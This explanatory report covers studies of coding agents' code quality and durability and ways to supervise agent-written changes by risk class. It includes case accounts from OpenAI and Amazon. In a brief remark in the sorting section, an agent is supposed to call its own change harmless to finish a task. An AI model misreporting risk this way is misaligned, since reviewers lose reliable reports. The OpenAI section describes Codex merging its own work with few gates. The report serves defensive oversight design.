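In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the concern that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon discard it. They followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025, comparing agents' lines with people's in the same project. When each pull request had equal weight, agents' lines were 17% less likely than people's to change at any given moment. The difference was no longer significant when each line had equal weight, which let a few huge pull requests dominate the result.

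The same researchers later reran the analysis in 88 variations in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as people's in nearly all the variations. The result for Devin, which works more independently, depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 variations showed Devin's code changing sooner than people's when every line counted as independent evidence, but only three did when the calculation allowed for one commit often changing many lines of a project at once.

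Agents' and people's code can last equally long but be changed for different reasons. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' and people's code changed at similar overall rates, but agents' code had a 46% higher rate of corrections, such as bug fixes and reverts. Agents' commits also introduced more security weaknesses, as measured by Semgrep. According to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's summary of *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix to the same file within 30 days, and the same agent wrote 69.6% of those fixes.

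The 46% figure is less certain than it looks, because a program identified corrections from commit messages and file names. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied the same study design to their own data, the result depended on how they classified the commits. Agents' code probably isn't disposable, but it may need more repairs.

Xia and Miller also found that a project's maintenance burden from agents' code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of merges that nobody had reviewed. Projects that skip review may have other weak habits, so requiring review might not reduce the burden by that much.

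### What falling density means in Java projects

Warnings and complexity mostly describe code inside a single function or file, while a program's architecture is the way its larger parts depend on one another. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) counted four architectural smells in 151 Java projects. One is a cyclic dependency. For example, if the online shop's invoice and customer modules call each other, developers can't safely change either one alone. The others are a module that too many others depend on and that itself depends on many, a module that relies on a less stable one, and a module that has grown far too large.

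Larsen and Moghaddam compared 74 projects that adopted agents with 77 similar ones, over the six months before and after adoption. The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% relative to the comparison projects. The estimates for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor separately were negative too. That sounds like an improvement in architecture, but the number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. In an invented project of 50,000 lines, those two changes would look like this:

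```
Before    300 smells / 50.0 thousand lines = 6.0 per thousand
After     303 smells / 56.4 thousand lines = 5.4 per thousand
```

The density falls by about 10% here, although the project has three more smells than before. (The published 6.7% is smaller mainly because the researchers add one to each density before taking the logarithm. Without that step they get 13.0%.) The negative estimates therefore mean that the new code diluted the old problems, not that anyone removed them.

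The result is still mildly good news, since smells could have increased in proportion to the code. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in the number of smells runs from about −8% to +11%, so smells may have grown almost as fast as the code. The analysis software also failed on some projects, especially the largest, and six months is a short time in which to see changes in architecture. Larsen and Moghaddam advise looking again after at least 12 months.

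### Why the results can differ

| Study | What it measures | Result for agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues; Agarwal and colleagues | Total warnings and complexity in a project | Higher |
| Kraishan | Security smells per pull request | Lower |
| Kraishan | Reverts per merged change | Lower for Codex, higher for Devin |
| Xia and Miller | Corrections to merged lines | Higher |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Architectural smells per thousand lines | Lower, with the total about the same |

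A project can get worse while each change gets better, if there are enough more changes. Take Kraishan's rates and suppose that a project doubles its output by switching from people to agents:

```
People    100 pull requests × 4.6% = 4.6 with a security smell
Agents    200 pull requests × 2.9% = 5.8 with a security smell
```

If the number of pull requests rises by more than 59%, the project takes in more smells than before, even though each pull request is less likely to contain one.

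Some of Kraishan's smell rates also include code that projects never merged. Among the pull requests whose files Kraishan retrieved, projects had merged nearly all of those by Codex, Cursor, Devin and people, but only about 60% of those by Copilot and Claude Code. SonarQube examines only code already in the project, after reviewers have rejected some changes and fixed others. If reviewers mostly reject bad changes, the merged code is cleaner than the proposed code, but a hurried team may merge nearly everything.

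Density and total can point in opposite directions, as the Java study shows. Larsen and Moghaddam compare the wrong quantities when they argue that Cursor made code worse per line, because warnings rose by 30% and code by only 28.6%. The 28.6% is the increase in lines added each month, and the total size of a project grows much more slowly.

The results differ partly because security and complexity are different properties. Deeply nested code, for example, can be free of hardcoded passwords. A team can therefore accept both that agents' individual changes were about as safe as people's on Kraishan's narrow measure and that projects became harder to understand after adopting agents.

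### Agents that inherit their own mistakes

Agents increasingly modify code that other agents wrote. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. They had agents do each task after the first twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the agent had produced in the earlier tasks. They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and a DeepSeek model.

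Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. The gap was wider when the tests for all earlier tasks also had to pass:

| Starting code | From developers' code | From the agent's own code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| The agent's code already failed an earlier test | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| The agent's code passed all earlier tests | 54.3% | 56.6% |

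*Share of later tasks that ended with the new and all earlier tests passing.*

In 68% of cases, the agent started from code in which one of its earlier tasks was already broken, and it almost never repaired the fault. When its earlier work was correct, it performed as well as when it started from the developers' code. Undetected defects therefore reduced these agents' later performance, with no measurable harm from how they had written their code.

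The tests were hidden, so the agents didn't know that anything was broken. A team that keeps a test for every finished task and runs them all on each change would have shown them the failures. The experiment is weaker evidence about complexity, because half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines and debt has little time to build up over three tasks. It also didn't test whether people found the agents' code harder to work with.

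### What to track, and for how long

A team needs records of individual changes and of the whole codebase, because either can look fine while the other gets worse.

For each merged pull request, a team should record whether an agent wrote it, which checks it passed, and any revert, bug fix or security fix it later needed. The person who makes the fix can name the pull request that caused the problem, which is more reliable than guessing from commit messages. The main count is at 90 days, and a first look at 30 days gives early warning.

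Warnings also need attention in those 90 days. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) traced 464,900 issues that AI-written commits had introduced into open-source projects and found that 22.7% were still in the latest version. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. The two groups contain different commits, but this suggests that issues a team doesn't fix in the first few months tend to stay. The study didn't include human-written commits for comparison, and about 14% of the issues in a checked sample were false alarms.

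For the codebase, the team should record the lines of code and the total warnings, complexity and duplication once a month. It can run the scanner on old versions from the repository to reconstruct the six months before it adopted the agent. The online shop's record might look like this:

| | At adoption | Six months later | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 50,000 | 60,000 | +20% |
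| Warnings | 400 | 440 | +10% |
| Warnings per thousand lines | 8.0 | 7.3 | −8% |
| Complexity | 6,000 | 8,400 | +40% |
| Complexity per thousand lines | 120 | 140 | +17% |

The shop has 40 more warnings, but its new code produces fewer per line than the old code. The problem is complexity, which has grown twice as fast as the code. The team can find the functions that contributed most, have the agent simplify them, and then run the tests to check that nothing else changed.

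Measuring complexity takes at least six months, as it was still rising then in the agent projects, and measuring architecture takes at least a year. If the company has another repository where nobody uses agents, it can record the same figures there and subtract the ordinary growth, as the researchers did. One comparison repository is weak evidence, but it may help show that a jump in warnings came from a new version of the scanner.

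## Choosing how much supervision a change needs

Reading every patch can cost more than ten times as much as generating them all, so a team has to decide which changes get the expensive controls. It should decide before the agent starts, because this choice also determines which data and accounts the agent may use.

### Sorting changes by the harm they could do

1. Write down the worst thing that a flaw in this change could plausibly do, and to whom.
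2. Ask whether the team could undo it. A revert brings back the old code, but it doesn't bring back a leaked invoice, a payment or an email to 4,000 customers.
3. Check whether the code can reach logins, money, personal data or a live system, including through the functions it calls.
4. Assign the highest class that any of these answers requires, then choose the controls.

```
high      it handles logins, money or personal data,
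          or the damage would be permanent
medium    it affects a live system or people act on its results,
          but the team could repair the damage
low       neither applies
```

One answer is enough to put a change in the high class, so a one-line edit to the login page belongs there even if everyone involved thinks it is trivial. A program can do most of the sorting from a list of sensitive folders and functions. It makes sense to let the program raise a change's class but let only a person lower it, because an agent could call its own change harmless in order to finish its task.

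Meta sorts changes this way on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that checks who or what wrote each change, excludes ineligible changes, and scores the rest for risk with a trained model. A language model then reviews the low-risk changes, fixed checks run, and the system automatically merges those that pass into the main version. Meta reports that this did not compromise production safety during the rollout. It also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". That figure can't be literally true, and low-risk changes would probably close faster than others under any system.

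The online shop might sort changes by how much supervision each needs. One is a prototype of a new design for the product pages, which one developer wants to try on a laptop. Another is an internal report that shows managers the weekly sales of each product.

| | Private prototype | Internal report | Invoice page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst plausible result | A wasted afternoon | The shop orders the wrong stock | Every customer's invoices leak |
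| Can the shop undo it? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| What the code reaches | Invented products | Sales totals from the live database | Logins, personal data, the live site |
| Class | Low | Medium | High |
| Instructions | A short prompt | "Ready for production", with a definition of each figure | Security skill, ownership rule, and a threat model before any code |
| Permissions | Sandbox with no real passwords | Read-only account that can see only totals | Test database with invented customers |
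| Tests | Try it out | Compare the result with a week whose totals are known | Two-customer test and table of addresses, both as gates |
| Scanners | Secrets and new packages | The same, plus static analysis as a warning | All of them, with the `require_owner` rule as a gate |
| Human review | None | Ten minutes from someone who knows the figures | Full reading by someone who knows the shop |

Unreviewed generation is sensible for the prototype as long as the prototype stays private. People tend to show a prototype to a colleague, then to a customer, and then leave it running. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng and colleagues advise treating generated applications as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users. The shop should therefore classify the prototype again before it gets a public address or real data, and may find it cheaper to have the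 agent rebuild it under the stricter controls.

The report's class depends on its permissions. If the agent and the finished program can read only totals, a mistake can't leak a customer's name. If a manager later asks for a list of the best customers, the report will handle personal data and move to the high class. The most likely fault in the totals-only version is a wrong number, for example because the query counts cancelled orders, and a security scanner won't find that.

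The invoice page needs every control in its column because each one misses some flaws. It should also record from the first day who opens which invoice. If a flaw gets through, the record can't prevent a leak, but the shop can use it to find out whose invoices leaked instead of having to warn every customer.

### What remains after several controls

Suppose that agents make 1,000 security-relevant changes. The starting rates below come from the replay of past vulnerabilities, and the catch rates are assumptions:

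```
Changes                                                  1,000
With a flaw, ordinary short prompt        25.7%            257
With a flaw, security-hardening skill     11.9%            119

Left after a scanner that catches 30%     119 × 0.70        83
Left after a reviewer who catches half     83 × 0.50        42

If the reviewer catches only 20% of
what the scanner missed                    83 × 0.80        67
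```

The replay used only tasks on which an agent had already introduced a vulnerability, so the figure of 257 is not a forecast for 1,000 ordinary changes. A team that has measured how often its own changes contain flaws before any checks should use that rate instead. If 5% of its changes start with a flaw and the controls work equally well, the figures per 1,000 changes fall to 50, 23, 16 and 8 (13 with the weaker reviewer).

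Measured catch rates for scanners vary widely. Firouzi and Ghafari found that CodeQL caught 34% of vulnerable AI-written samples and Semgrep caught 54%. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a group of free tools detected 8 of 31 planted defects (26%), of which Semgrep alone detected two. *Broken by Default* reports the lowest rates, with CodeQL finding none of 90 proven flaws. Semgrep flagged two, but only because the same code also used an unsafe function for joining text.

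| Scanner result | Catch rate | Flaws left of 119 | After a 50% reviewer | After a 20% reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL in *Broken by Default* | 0% | 119 | 60 | 95 |
| Free tools in *Fixed or Deleted?* | 26% | 88 | 44 | 71 |
| Assumption | 30% | 83 | 42 | 67 |
| CodeQL in Firouzi and Ghafari | 34% | 79 | 39 | 63 |
| Semgrep in Firouzi and Ghafari | 54% | 55 | 27 | 44 |

So 30% is a reasonable guess for a mixture of flaws, but it is much too high for a team whose flaws are mostly missing ownership checks. The skill may lower the rate further, because a security checklist probably prevents the well-known mistakes that scanners would otherwise catch.

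The method in the last row raises many false alarms, although its result looks best. Semgrep flagged 40% of Firouzi and Ghafari's samples, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 31% of the secure ones. It would catch 64 of the 119 flawed changes and, at that rate, raise false alarms on about 270 of the other 881.

Both reviewer rates are guesses. The lower one allows for reviewers missing the same flaws, as the models did in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Opus 5.5 rejected 53% of all the wrong patches there, but only 25% of those that Haiku 5.5 had accepted. The drop may be larger or smaller for security flaws, and when a person reviews code after a scanner.

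The two scenarios also describe different reviewers. Someone who catches half of all 119 flaws would catch at least 29% of the flaws left after this scanner, not 20%. The minimum applies if that person would have found all 36 flaws that the scanner stops, because they would still have to find about 24 of the other 83 to reach half. In that case about 60 flaws remain, as many as the reviewer would leave without the scanner, and the scanner only saves the reviewer some work.

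On these figures, the skill prevents 138 flaws before review. At Haynes's rates for reading, reviewing all 1,000 changes costs $50,000, or about $1,200 for each flaw found by the better reviewer and $3,000 for each found by the weaker one. That is a low price for an invoice page but far too high for a prototype. The calculation leaves out security tests because the share of flaws they catch depends on which tests the team has written. A test with two customers is likely to catch missing ownership checks more reliably than either the scanner or the reviewer.

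### OpenAI's product without handwritten code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and the automatic checks. Three engineers started in late August 2025. Five months later the repository had about a million lines and 1,500 merged pull requests, or roughly 670 lines per pull request. At the reported pace of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day to read all the new code, and the team chose other forms of supervision.

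For each change, Codex gets its own running copy of the application, with separate logs and measurements that disappear when the task is done. But it has wide permissions in the repository and often merges its own pull requests.

The team first tried one large `AGENTS.md`. It crowded out the task and filled up with old rules, and the agent couldn't tell which rules still applied. The file now has about 100 lines and mainly points to more detailed documents. Automatic checks verify that those documents are current and correctly linked.

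Codex tests its work by operating the application in a browser. When it gets a bug report, it can reproduce the fault, record a video of it, write the fix and record a second video that shows the fault is gone. It can also query the logs, so an engineer can ask for a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds and expect Codex to measure the startup time.

Structural rules divide each business area into fixed layers, from data types to the user interface, and allow code to depend on them in only one direction. Custom linters (small static analysis programs, also written by Codex) and structural tests enforce these rules, and their error messages add repair instructions directly to the agent's context. In the online shop, such a rule could forbid pages from reading the invoice table except through a layer that checks ownership.

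Codex then reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, and revises the change until they all approve it. People can review a pull request but don't have to, and few checks can block a merge. If a test fails only now and then, the team often deals with it in a later run.

For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", because Codex copied weak patterns it found in the code. They replaced the Friday cleanups with written principles and background agents that look for violations and propose small corrections. A person can review most of these corrections in under a minute.

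OpenAI estimates that the work took about a tenth as long as writing the code by hand would have, and reports that hundreds of its employees have used the product. Both figures come from the company, which sells the tool. Lopopolo gives no defect rate, vulnerability count or comparison with another team, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how the architecture will hold up over years. The account therefore shows that a small team can keep such a repository working for five months, but not how secure the result is. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it.

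Lopopolo justifies having few gates on the grounds that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up work, and adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with few changes. The number of changes seems the wrong criterion, because a quick repair doesn't always undo the harm. Correction is easy in an internal test product because a colleague reports the fault and an agent repairs it. If the invoice page leaks customers' invoices, the repair is just as quick, but it doesn't help the customers whose invoices have already been exposed.

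### Amazon's approvals after its outages

Most public information about how Amazon supervises AI-assisted changes comes from leaked documents, and the company disputes important parts of it. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a March 2026 Financial Times report that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. This "senior approval rule" is often repeated, but Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement, so the rule is not an established fact.

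The report followed several outages of Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to the Financial Times, a document for an internal meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting.

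Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. An engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is true only if the engineer alone is responsible for trusting the advice. Supervision that covers only code would have missed this incident, because the tool answered a question and wrote no code.

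NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, reports that a March 2 outage triggered partly by Amazon's AI tool Q led to about 120,000 lost orders. A March 5 outage led to 6.3 million, according to the same report, after someone released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. If these figures are right, Amazon lost about 50 times as many orders in the outage with no reported AI cause. An approval rule that people can skip would not have prevented that outage.

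The same documents describe a 90-day reset for about 335 systems that directly affect customers:

| Control | Reported practice at Amazon |
| --- | --- |
| Permissions | No release without a record in the internal documentation and approval tool |
| Automatic rules | A system checks each change against the company's central reliability rules |
| Review | Two people review the work before the change |
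| Later | More safeguards, some with fixed rules and some that use agents |

The account mentions tighter reliability testing but no new tests of individual features. This list doesn't necessarily conflict with Amazon's denial, which concerns new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Requiring two reviewers for every change to a critical system would apply no matter who or what wrote the change. That is also a better rule than one limited to AI-assisted engineers, because it depends on what the change can damage and doesn't require anyone to prove whether an agent was involved.

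The cause of a December 2025 interruption at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is also disputed. The Decoder summarizes a Financial Times report that AWS's AI tools had the permissions of a human operator and that no second person had to review their actions. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role and points out that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. Both accounts describe permissions that were too broad. Amazon says it now requires peer review for access to production systems, the kind of check the report said was missing.

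Outsiders can't determine how much AI contributed. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data for independent analysis. It doesn't appear to have published outage figures from before and after the 90 days either, so the reset is evidence of what a large company considered necessary, but not of what works. In November, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the company's guidelines for engineers now emphasize results for customers over how much AI they use.

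### Signs that a regime has stopped working

A regime can stop working while every box still gets its tick. The online shop could compare a few numbers every quarter. Here is an invented case in which all of them have worsened:

| Measure | January to March | July to September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median size of a high-risk change | 150 lines | 400 lines |
| Median reading time | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
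| Reading time per 100 lines | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Exceptions to gates, per 100 merges | 2 | 9 |
| Scanner warnings open for more than 30 days | 15 | 70 |
| Vulnerabilities first reported by a user | 0 of 6 | 3 of 7 |

Supervision usually weakens first through shorter reviews of larger changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that significant lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. Over the same period, the share of changes that got a timely review fell. The shop's reviewers in the table may still approve every change in good faith, but at five minutes per 100 lines they probably aren't checking who can open each address.

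Adding another approver is often a poor way to increase supervision. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval unreliable when people have to give it repeatedly, three months after the company reportedly began to require two reviewers for critical systems. A second reviewer helps if each reviewer has a different question to answer. If both skim the same 400 lines, they spend twice the time and miss similar problems. Limiting the size of high-risk changes would work better, as would having the agent produce fewer of them until the reviewers catch up.

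An increase in exceptions can mean that a gate is wrong too often or that people have learned to get around it. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorization requirements among the causes of Amazon's incidents. Each exception should have a named person, a reason and an end date. If most exceptions are due to false alarms from one rule, the team should fix that rule or turn it into a warning. If most are due to deadlines, the gate is probably working, and someone with the authority to move the deadline should have to sign each exception.

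Warnings that stay unresolved for a long time show that nobody is acting on what the supervision finds. The count of old warnings should include the agent's own security remarks. Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness prevent an agent from finishing until every risk the agent has named is resolved. The shop could apply a simple version of this by blocking any high-risk merge until every security remark from the agent or a reviewing model has been answered.

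A vulnerability that a user finds has got past every control, so the shop should investigate even a single one. The numbers are too small to show a trend, and three of seven could be due to bad luck or one attentive customer. But for each case the shop can ask which control should have caught the flaw, whether that control ran, and whether the change was in the right class. Lopopolo reports that the team at OpenAI turns review comments and users' bug reports into documentation or automatic rules. If a customer reports that the invoice export includes other people's invoices, the shop can add the export to its table of addresses.
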